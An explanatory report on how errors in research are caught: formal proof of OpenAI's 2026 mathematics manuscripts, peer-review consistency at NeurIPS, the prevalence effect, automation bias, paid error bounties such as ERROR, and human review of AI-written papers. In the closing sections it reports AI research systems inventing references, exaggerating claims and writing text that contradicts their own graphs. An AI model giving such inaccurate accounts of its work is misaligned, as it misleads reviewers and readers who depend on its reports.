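OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten new results that the company published in August 2026, with a Lean proof of each. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and many of the manuscripts had no formal proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had been checked in Lean. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step because it didn't follow from the earlier ones.

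By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. On 12 November, Xena still counted only three withdrawals. That is encouraging, but five weeks is a short time to check about 400 manuscripts that have no Lean code, given that 12 referees spent four years on the Kepler proof. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, OpenAI itself warns that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

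Estimates of how much OpenAI formalized depend on what one counts. Xena says around 45% of the papers had some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues say 42% had a complete formal proof. Quanta Magazine says about a third of the results had a complete formal proof.

Some of the difference may come from files that prove less than the paper does. Xena found about 38 theorems, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the files covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume they did.

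Buzzard saw no reason to expect problems in the other files, though nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the papers. Where the statements match and the code passes Lean's checks, the theorems are proved, and no referee needs to recheck the argument for correctness.

### Which claims can take this form

Outside mathematics, claims about software are the clearest candidates for machine-checked proof. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the file-compression library zlib in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input, whereas tests can cover only some. Such a proof needs an exact specification, which is easy to write for compression because unpacking a compressed file must give back the original.

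Researchers can also formalize the mathematical parts of an empirical paper. They could prove that a statistical method gives unbiased estimates under certain assumptions, that an algorithm always finishes within a given number of steps, or that the paper's code computes the intended statistic.

No proof can establish assumptions about the world, such as that the patients in the sleeping pill trial slept in equally quiet wards, or that the people who answered a survey resemble those who didn't. Someone could prove that a program correctly counts the replies in which an AI model apologises, but not that those replies are refusals. Lean can confirm a proof that any AI system with certain properties will never take a certain action, but people still have to find out whether a real system has those properties.

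## Time, expertise, workload and attention

Proof assistants can check only claims written in a formal language, so people still have to check most research by reading it. How many errors they find may depend on how long they read, what they know, how much else they have to review and whether they expect to find anything wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on the effect of expectations, though mostly with pictures rather than papers. The evidence on time, expertise and workload is mainly correlational and comes from comparing people or conferences that already differed, perhaps in several ways at once.

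### Time per review

*Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* cites an estimate that refereeing takes more than 100 million hours a year worldwide. The time spent on one paper can be short. In the BMJ training trial, the two groups compared in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* spent an average of 117 and 109 minutes reviewing a paper.

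In the studies described so far, people mostly chose their own pace. Programmers who spent longer on a program found no more of its faults, and readers who spent longer on the stem cell article found only slightly more discrepancies. These results could hide a real benefit of extra time, because someone who finds a paper hard will probably take longer and still miss more. An experimenter could test whether longer reviews catch more errors by randomly assigning reviewers to spend two hours or six.

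*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that reviews submitted after the deadline for the 2014 NeurIPS AI conference were shorter, with higher scores and lower stated confidence. Rushed reviewers may have given authors the benefit of the doubt. But reviewers with little interest in a paper may also submit late and write less, so time pressure may not have made the reviews worse.

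### Which reviewers do better

In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) looked for traits that predict good reviewing. They surveyed 306 experienced reviewers at a specialty journal, whose editors had rated 2,856 of their reviews over four years. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal predicted the ratings. In a letter about the study, *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, Kulstad (2007) pointed out that it had not examined how much time reviewers spent reviewing, and suggested asking them.

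An earlier study of a general medical journal did find that editors gave higher ratings to reviewers with a background in statistics or epidemiology, according to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (Proctor, Dada and colleagues, 2023). The two journals may have needed different skills.

Both studies relied on editors' ratings of the reviews, and Proctor and colleagues note that editors agree only modestly about which reviews are good. Callaham and Tercier had about nine ratings per reviewer, so much of the random disagreement should have averaged out. A bigger problem is that an editor may rate a clear and thorough report highly even though it misses a fatal flaw. Randomised trials have found different results for ratings and error detection. Telling reviewers that others would learn their names slightly improved the rated quality of their reports, but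 in the 1998 BMJ experiment, reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more errors than those who did not.

The journal already considered the reviewers in Callaham and Tercier's study qualified, so the study shows only that a CV is a poor guide to which of them will write the best reviews. It can't show that expertise is unimportant. Better evidence that expertise matters comes from the Spanish trials, in which manuscripts improved more when the journal added a statistical referee.

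*The present and future of peer review* argues that it is hard to find reviewers who can judge every part of a paper. One result appears in the 2021 NeurIPS review form, where reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The descriptions of the three lowest levels all included a statement that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. A reviewer could therefore be "fairly confident" in a verdict without having carefully checked the proofs, which could go unchecked if each reviewer left them to the others.

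Experience doesn't seem to make reviewers steadily better. *Peer Review*, a guide for reviewers, summarises a 14-year study by Callaham and McCulloch in which most reviewers' ratings fell over time. The suggested reasons were cognitive changes, competing priorities and rising expectations. If editors came to expect more, the ratings could have fallen without the reviews getting worse.

Callaham (2007) had been more optimistic in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a reply to letters about the earlier study. Good reviewers usually stayed good for many years, though a modest proportion got worse, and the journal had to drop some who had once been reliable. Both accounts could be true if the typical decline was slow. Callaham recommended that journals rate every review and check the ratings about once a year.

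### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS tested whether different reviewers reach the same decision. The organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. The authors knew about the experiment. In 2021, the committees did not know which papers had a second set of reviewers.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
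| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Cortes and Lawrence give the 2014 disagreement rate as 25.0%, but the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, which is 25.9%. The 2021 rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the 2021 rate would be 26.6%.

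Many of the disagreements were not about errors. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023) asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers in 2021 to look at the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's.

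In some cases, however, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The conference accepted a paper if either committee voted to accept it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers because of this exception, including one chosen as a spotlight, an honour given to about 3% of submissions. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

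When only one of two committees reports a real flaw, the other has missed it, so these cases put an upper limit on the detection rate. If this happened with 40% of flawed papers, the average detection rate could be at most 80%, and it would be lower if both committees missed some flaws. The cases don't give the rate itself, because nobody knows how many fatal flaws both committees found or both missed. If each committee independently had a one-in-three chance of catching a flaw, both would catch it 11% of the time, exactly one would 44% of the time, and neither would 44% of the time.

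High agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that they catch errors. In an example from Cortes and Lawrence, two committees that choose papers by the number of references would make consistent decisions, but not correct ones.

The committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If two committees differ only by chance and their scores correlate at *r*, neither committee's scores can correlate above √*r* with the papers' true quality, however one defines quality. For 2021, that limit is about 0.77.

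Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each score as the sum of the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's particular view of that paper. After they removed generosity, the reviewer's particular view accounted for half of the remaining variance. They call this part subjective, but it would also include a low score from the one reviewer who noticed that a proof was wrong. Simply averaging the scores would partly cancel out that correct detection.

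Committees agreed even less about ethical problems. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the two sets had worked independently and flagged only papers that deserved it, each set would have found about 13% of those papers. That estimate is probably too low, because reviewers were unsure what to flag.

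### More submissions and more reviewers

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. (The article calls this an increase of more than 220%, but it is 128%.) *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before.

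AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, so it had fewer submissions per member than the year before. The growth therefore changed who did the reviewing more than it changed each person's workload. Verma writes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing in academia. The Decoder reports that recruiting ever more reviewers at NeurIPS caused problems with oversight, thoroughness and matching papers to reviewers who know the subject.

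Assigning a paper to a reviewer from the wrong field may do more harm than assigning it to an inexperienced one. Rank and training did not predict good reviews in Callaham and Tercier's study, and novices given a narrow task caught far more switched outcomes than ordinary reviewers. But a reviewer who doesn't know the field can't recognise that a baseline is too weak or that someone has already published the idea.

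The NeurIPS experiments show no sign that decisions became less consistent as the conference grew. Submissions rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, while disagreement stayed about the same. The 2014 sample was small, so the true rate of disagreement that year could have been anywhere from about 19% to 33%, and a moderate change in either direction is possible. The experiments measured agreement rather than errors found, and submissions have more than doubled since 2021. In 2025 reviewers passed papers with fabricated references, but that doesn't show whether reviewers at a smaller conference would have caught them.

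AI tools add to the amount of work that needs checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output, though this could still leave them with most of the time they saved. The survey relied on self-reported times and did not measure how many errors the scientists found.

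Within weeks, Gusev and Bernal Neira's AI agents produced research that the two thought would take them at least several months to review. Referees normally assume that a paper's authors have already checked it. If authors submit work they had no time to check, the referee is the first person to check it.

### Rare targets

A reviewer with enough time and knowledge may still miss an error because they don't expect one. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans, and the researchers controlled how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

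*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two likely reasons people miss rare targets more often. People who rarely see a target stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report one. Requiring stronger evidence also reduces false alarms.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested another possible cause, that after hundreds of pictures without a target, people may press the "no" key out of habit and realise their mistake a moment later. Twenty people looked for a tool among toys, birds, fruit and other objects, and half of them were allowed to correct their previous answer.

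| Search | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures like baggage scans (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7% | 30% |
| Tools, no corrections (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% | 31% |
| Tools, corrections allowed (Fleck and Mitroff) | 4% | 10% |
| Breast cancers, experienced radiologists | 12% | 30% |
| Illegal items in a baggage-screening game | 8% | 73% |

Hasty keypresses seem to explain much of the original result, but Fleck and Mitroff went too far in concluding that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct themselves. The miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have failed to confirm a real effect.

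*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had radiologists read the same cancer cases either mixed in with ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, or in a set with many cancers. The radiologists missed more of the cancers in ordinary screening. Hasty responses can't easily explain this result, because radiologists usually take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 laboratory study that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease.

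The figures for the game come from *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. But it suggests that people can miss rare targets even while finding common ones.

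These results apply only partly to reading papers. People searching for a hammer know what it looks like and answer within seconds. A referee can revise a report before sending it, and often can't recognise an error without working something out. The misses also follow a different pattern. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people who miss a letter in a display are usually no more likely than before to miss it when they see the same display again, so a second look helps a great deal. In the stem cell article, by contrast, all 260 readers missed the same impossible patient.

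Referees also find faults in most manuscripts, but any particular kind of serious error may be rare. A referee who often sees small samples and almost never sees test data leak into the training data may, like the players of the game, stop looking for it. This is plausible but untested. The experiments with planted errors put between 5 and 23 mistakes in each manuscript, so they don't show how well reviewers find one serious error in a long run of sound papers. Someone could test this by giving reviewers batches in which either half of the papers or one in fifty had a planted flaw.

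Attempts to remove the prevalence effect have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project that tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of pictures with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

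*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* spread known targets through the task instead, again with feedback. People then found more of the rare targets, but mainly the kind they had seen in the probes. If the same is true of research, a journal that plants arithmetic errors in the papers it sends to reviewers may make them better at catching arithmetic errors but not much better at catching other kinds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

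### Trusting a machine's answer

When people check research with an AI system's help, its answer changes what they expect to find. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A referee could make either mistake, by repeating an AI reviewer's false objection or by passing a flawed proof because the AI reviewer didn't mention the flaw.

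*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

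Part of that gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice hurting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that measured the two effects separately. Correct AI advice improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.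 If the sound advice on the other three cases helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores on the affected cases by about twice as much.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinical work, found no sign of automation bias. Researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment. This is some evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. But nobody planted wrong advice, so the test did not show how the doctors would respond to it.

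These studies are about diagnosis, where a doctor can form an independent opinion of the case within minutes. Deference to AI may be a bigger problem in research, which is harder to check, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. A more accurate system could also make its remaining errors harder to catch. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave readers many chances to become suspicious. A checker who sees one wrong answer in a thousand has good reason to trust the system and little practice at catching its errors.

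## Paying people to find errors

Referees usually work unpaid, and readers who find a mistake in a published paper seldom gain anything by reporting it. Some important errors are found only by luck. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment and found that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but maintained that their overall conclusion was right.

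In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, uses this case to argue that science needs a more systematic way to find mistakes. In February 2024 Elson, Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan started ERROR, which pays people to check influential papers. They modelled it on bug bounties, the rewards software companies offer outsiders who report security flaws.

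### How ERROR works

ERROR began with highly cited psychology papers published since 2015, though it has also audited one from 2014. The team asks the authors for permission, data and code, then finds a reviewer with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The reviewer writes a report, and the authors can respond. A third person, the recommender, then decides how serious the errors are, and ERROR publishes the report, the response and the decision.

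Reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper even if they find nothing. They can also earn a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, according to The Publication Plan's *Uncovering scientific errors* (2024). The biggest bonuses are for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. Authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

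The University of Bern provided 250,000 francs (about $289,000) to review a planned 100 papers over four years, or one every two weeks. Progress has been much slower. Elson reported in *The ERROR project* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that the team had published four reviews by July 2025.

### What the audits found

Six of ERROR's reports, including two that appear to be later than Elson's count, reached these decisions:

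| Subject of the paper | Main problems | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Racial prejudice and police killings (2018) | A model that did not properly adjust for population | Major |
| Well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic (2020) | Missing corrections for multiple tests; repeated answers treated as independent | Moderate |
| Brain activity when people stop themselves from acting (2018) | Miscopied values, overlooked papers, a coding mistake in a figure | Minor |
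| Predicting romantic desire (2017) | Wrongly transcribed numbers, undocumented handling of missing data | Minor |
| Empathy between groups (2014) | Code that needed repair, rounding and reporting errors | Minor |
| Attitudes to genetically modified food (2019) | Likely typos, and problems that an independent rerun could have caught | Minor |

All six papers contained errors, but only one had an error that undermined a core conclusion. With so few papers, the true rate of major errors could be from below 1% to 64%.

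The major error was in a paper that linked police killings of Black people to the racial prejudice of White residents in the same region. To account for the number of Black people living in each region, the paper subtracted the Black percentage of residents from the Black percentage of people killed by police. Suppose Black people make up 5% of residents and 10% of those killed in one region, and 30% and 60% in another. They are overrepresented twofold in both, but the difference is 5 points in the first region and 30 in the second. Anything that varies with the Black share of the population, possibly including White residents' prejudice, can then seem to predict police killings.

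ERROR's reviewer, Will Lowe, used a model that adjusted for population more effectively, and the link with racial prejudice was no longer significant. A separate measure of how strongly people associate Black people with weapons still predicted the killings, according to *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*. A good statistical referee might have questioned the subtraction after reading the manuscript, but would have needed the data to show that only one of the two findings depended on it.

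The main text of the pandemic paper would have misled a referee. It said that the authors had corrected for running many tests, but they had done so only for results in the supplement. *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* found that 11 of the 42 significant results in the article were no longer significant after correction. ERROR still rated the errors as moderate because the core conclusions held.

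The reviewer of the romantic desire study thought some estimates of how well a model predicted attraction were too optimistic. However, the researchers had also tested their models on a separate group of people, and *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* says this second test protected the main conclusions. The audit of the empathy paper had another benefit. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* says the paper's code did not work at first, but the reviewer repaired it and reproduced the main results, and the authors promised to post working code and clean data.

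Even with the data and code, auditors miss errors. The first paper ERROR audited was a study by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel that included a literature review. Russell Poldrack of Stanford checked a tenth of the reviewed papers and found some wrongly copied values. When Wessel's trainees rechecked all the papers, they found more mistakes and made new ones, The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error at least once, which they could not detect by comparing their entries. He also estimated a 96% chance that the data set still contained at least one error that ERROR's review had missed, Nature reports.

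The audits don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors they missed. ERROR could estimate the total by having two people audit some papers separately and comparing their lists of errors, as with Pólya's two proofreaders.

Poldrack also said he had been checking whether Wessel had done the work correctly, not looking for problems with the study's design or interpretation as he would in ordinary peer review. A badly designed study could therefore pass this kind of audit.

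### The cost of finding a major error

If ERROR audits 100 papers for 250,000 francs, each audit will cost 2,500 francs. At one major error per six papers, each major error found will cost 15,000 francs, or about $17,000.

The published pay scale gives a similar figure. Reviewers' fees for the six papers would come to at most 6,000 francs, payments to authors to 2,500 and the bonus for the major error to at most 2,500. The total is 11,000 francs, plus some smaller bonuses and the cost of running the project. But both figures depend on a single major error. If the true rate is between 1% and 64%, finding a major error costs between about 4,000 and 250,000 francs.

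Converting ERROR's fees into hours allows a comparison with ordinary review. Wessel mentioned a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year, or about $28 an hour. At that rate, ERROR's maximum basic fee would pay for roughly 40 hours, so six audits would take about 240 hours and find one major error. The BMJ's reviewers spent about two hours on a paper and found roughly 30% of the major errors. If one paper in six had a major error, such a reviewer would have to read about 20 papers, which would take 40 hours, to find one major error.

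Ordinary review looks six times cheaper on this calculation, but the two methods find different errors. ERROR finds errors that survived ordinary review, some of which are visible only in the data or code. Another referee with only the manuscript would probably miss many of them too.

Whether an audit is worth the money depends on what people would otherwise do with the flawed result. Elson argues that funders spend money on incorrect research and also miss the chance to fund something better. In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues add the cost of later grants that build on the mistake.

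Suppose a funder is about to spend 300,000 francs following up a finding, and a 2,500-franc audit has a 50% chance of catching a major error if there is one. If one such finding in six has a major error, the audit would save 25,000 francs on average. If only one in 50 does, it would still save an average of 3,000 francs, slightly more than it costs. Auditing a paper that nobody plans to use would probably be a waste of money.

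### Other ways to pay

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long sent a cheque for $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. The amount is too small to pay for the search, and many recipients have kept the cheques as souvenirs. Such a token reward works for famous books with devoted readers, but most papers have few readers who would check them for the honour.

Before ERROR, Arslan set aside €2,500 to pay for errors in his own work. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, offers €400 for a coding error that changes the main conclusion in an abstract, €50 for one that changes a number but no conclusion, and a beer for a typo. Errors in preprints earn more than those in published papers because they are easier to correct. (The page says that one person can earn at most €760 for five items, but the five most valuable kinds add up to €770.)

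An earlier form for reporting errors anonymously had brought in only one submission, but that one led to a published correction. Arslan also keeps a public list of mistakes, which includes a coding error in a 2023 paper written with Elson, Hussey and another colleague. The error changed one of the paper's conclusions, and Arslan found it only after publication, which shows that researchers who specialise in finding errors can make serious ones too.

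In the Red Team Challenge of 2020, Nicholas Coles, Leo Tiokhin, Daniël Lakens and colleagues paid five scientists to criticise a manuscript before submission. Criticism at that stage can still change the paper, whereas ERROR can only recommend a correction. After ERROR audited Wessel's paper, the journal's editor decided that the errors did not warrant a correction.

Other schemes pay for related work. The Unjournal commissions public evaluations of research and aimed to pay evaluators an average of $450 in 2025, whether or not they found errors. The Medical Evidence Project, which began in 2025, employs investigators to look for unreliable studies that affect medical guidelines. Researchers know their own work best and usually have the most to lose by reporting a mistake in it. Retraction Watch (2026) announced a $2,500 prize for researchers who discover substantial errors in their own published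 work and try to correct the record.

Software bounties have a longer record. GitHub, which hosts software projects, received 7,050 reports in the first two years of its bounty programme, according to its *Two years of bounties*. Only a quarter deserved further review. GitHub paid $95,300 for 102 medium-to-high-risk flaws, or about $930 each.

That is far below ERROR's cost per major error, but the GitHub figure leaves out most of the work. GitHub pays only for successful searches, so people who find nothing work unpaid. Its staff also had to sort through 69 reports for each of those 102 flaws. At ten minutes per report, that would add more than 11 hours of work per flaw.

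### Objections and replies

ERROR's most serious problem as a measure of the literature is that authors can refuse. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, but only 17 authors had agreed. Most of the others had not replied, and some said they had lost the data or could not legally share them. Authors who agree may be unusually careful, or at least keep better records. If 5% of their papers had major errors, compared with 20% of everyone else's, ERROR would report a rate of 5%, when the true rate across all 134 selected papers was 18%.

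The first paper audited was chosen even less randomly. Wessel knew Elson from college, helped choose the paper, and wanted one without co-authors so that nobody else would be embarrassed. Elson accepts that requiring consent excludes many highly cited papers, but says ERROR needs authors to supply data and code and researchers to tolerate the project.

Digital Science's *The TL;DR on… ERROR* raises the concern that rewards will encourage people to look for errors for profit rather than for the good of science. A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested that an author could plant a mistake, have a friend report it and share the payment. Elson replied that a few thousand francs wouldn't be worth waiting years for a paper to become influential. Another organiser added that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose the reviewer.

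A more realistic danger is that a reviewer will exaggerate an error to earn a bigger bonus. Paying a basic fee reduces the temptation to report trivial problems, and the recommender decides how serious the errors are. Arslan's personal bounty pays little for faults that are hard to judge objectively, such as a missing citation, so that neither side has much reason to argue. But an organiser who wants to show that error checking is worthwhile might also be inclined to judge an error severely. Publishing the authors' response at least lets readers compare the two sides.

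Paying more may not produce enough reviewers. Hussey thinks an auditor may need more technical knowledge than the paper's authors, including a sense of which mistakes are likely. Many people with these skills are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who could harm their careers by criticising a senior scientist. ERROR tries to account for this risk when it matches reviewers with authors. Hussey has also taught a master's course in error detection since 2023.

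Wessel thought that publishers could afford to pay for error checks before publication but never would. Poldrack doubted that there would be enough people to do the work unless researchers submitted perhaps a tenth as many papers, though strong financial incentives might help.

Language models make searching for errors much cheaper. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to find errors in papers with language models, is named after a 2024 study of toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen tools. The study gave 7,000 times 60 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made people's exposure look close to a safety limit when it was less than a tenth of that limit. *Just Ask the Model* puts the cost of a detailed critique from one open-source AI reviewer at about $4 per paper. ERROR's planned budget for one paper would buy about 700 of these critiques, but someone would still have to check which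 of the reported errors were real.

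## What reviewers caught in papers written by AI

Since 2025, people have reviewed some papers written by language models. Most reviews contained scores or decisions rather than lists of errors, so they can't be used to calculate detection rates. In a few cases, someone also examined the code or logs, which shows what a reader could have missed from the paper alone.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

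The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with university researchers, uses language models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o to propose research ideas, write and run code, analyse the results and write the paper. With the organisers' consent, its makers submitted three of its papers to a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones.

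Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that one of three AI-written papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The other two scored too low. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand.

This was not a demanding test. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, three typical submissions would have had about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The information scientist Jodi Schneider said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well.

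People had also chosen which papers to submit. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the system proposed about 40 ideas and its makers picked three. The system then wrote several papers on each idea, and the makers submitted the best one for each without editing it. One in three is therefore not the success rate for the system's papers in general.

The accepted paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new arithmetic expressions made of familiar parts. The method penalised the network during training if its internal representation changed too much from one symbol to the next. The penalty didn't help. The reviewers liked the analysis of the negative result, but asked why the penalty should work and wanted tests on other networks and more realistic tasks.

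The makers found more serious problems when they examined the paper and its code. The training and test data overlapped by about 57%. The network could have memorised many of the test answers, so the experiment is a poor test of how it handles new expressions. The paper's interpretation of a graph of the network's errors on held-out data was also wrong. In another graph, one kind of network clearly did better than another, contrary to the paper's text.

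A reviewer would have needed the code or data to find the overlap, but the mistakes about the graphs were visible in the paper. Neither of the two published reviews mentions them, nor does the makers' summary of all three reviews.

The paper was also unclear about what the penalty applied to. It applied to the embeddings, the numbers that represent the input symbols, but the makers worried that readers would think it applied to the network's hidden states. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake, despite reporting fairly high confidence. In the other published review, the reviewer gave a 6 and chose a confidence level that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

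The makers considered the paper a borderline accept for a workshop, so the reviewers' decision was defensible. But as in the BMJ experiments, a reasonable decision does not show that the reviewers noticed the paper's errors.

### Ratings of later papers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 253 complete submissions. Three language models scored all of them, a human expert read each of the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. No human expert reviewed the other 174, so nobody can tell from the conference how many of the submissions an expert would have considered sound.

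One expert saw that a paper about imitating human writing did not fully analyse its three datasets, and suspected that it had reported only its favourable results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had called the same paper technically flawless. Experts also thought some papers were technically correct but unoriginal. The human co-authors had already noticed faulty code, invented references and exaggerated claims while working with the models, and they may not have corrected everything.

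The organisers report accepting about 12% of the submissions in which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, compared with about 21% of those with more human involvement. A gap of that size could be due to chance.

Human ratings from 2026 vary widely. In May, *MLReplicate* (2026) described ten AI-written papers that had passed an automated review. Each then went to three human reviewers, whose average ratings ranged from borderline reject to reject. In July, *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) reported that one person had given five AI-written bioinformatics manuscripts an average of 7 out of 10. The reviewer criticized presentation more harshly than method. All five manuscripts were hard to read, and the two weakest had problems such as missing figures and invented or empty citations.

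The best ratings come from *ScientistTwo* (2026), published in September. This system, which mainly used Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, starts with the problem and code from a published machine-learning paper and tries to improve on its results. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of its papers with accepted papers by people, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 means equal. The AI-written papers averaged 3.0 overall, with 3.5 for their choice of benchmarks and comparison methods and 2.9 for the soundness of their own methods.

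There was probably some progress between May and September, but the results are hard to compare because the papers, reviewers and scales all differed, and ScientistTwo's developers ran their own evaluation. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, notes that its human panel read only that system's papers, so the comparison with other systems had to rely on an AI reviewer.

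Equal ratings don't mean equal numbers of errors, either. In the invented antibiotics trial, a positive result led reviewers to rate the methods higher but find fewer errors. ScientistTwo abandons ideas that don't work, so the reviewers mostly read about successes. Most accepted papers by people also report successes, so this may not have biased the comparison, but it could have made the reviewers less critical of both kinds of paper.

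### Invented references

A language model can produce a plausible title, list of authors and year for a paper that doesn't exist. The Agents4Science organisers had software search the web for every reference in the submissions. It found no match for at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers (56%). Some of the unmatched references may have been real but obscure.

Models from 2026 still invented references, though apparently less often. A version of ScientistTwo without a reference checker wrote 50 papers, and an audit found that 19 of their 1,840 references were invented. That is only 1% of the references, but as many as 19 of the 50 papers (38%) could have contained one. When the developers added an agent that looked up each reference and corrected the false ones, the audit found no invented references among 1,814.

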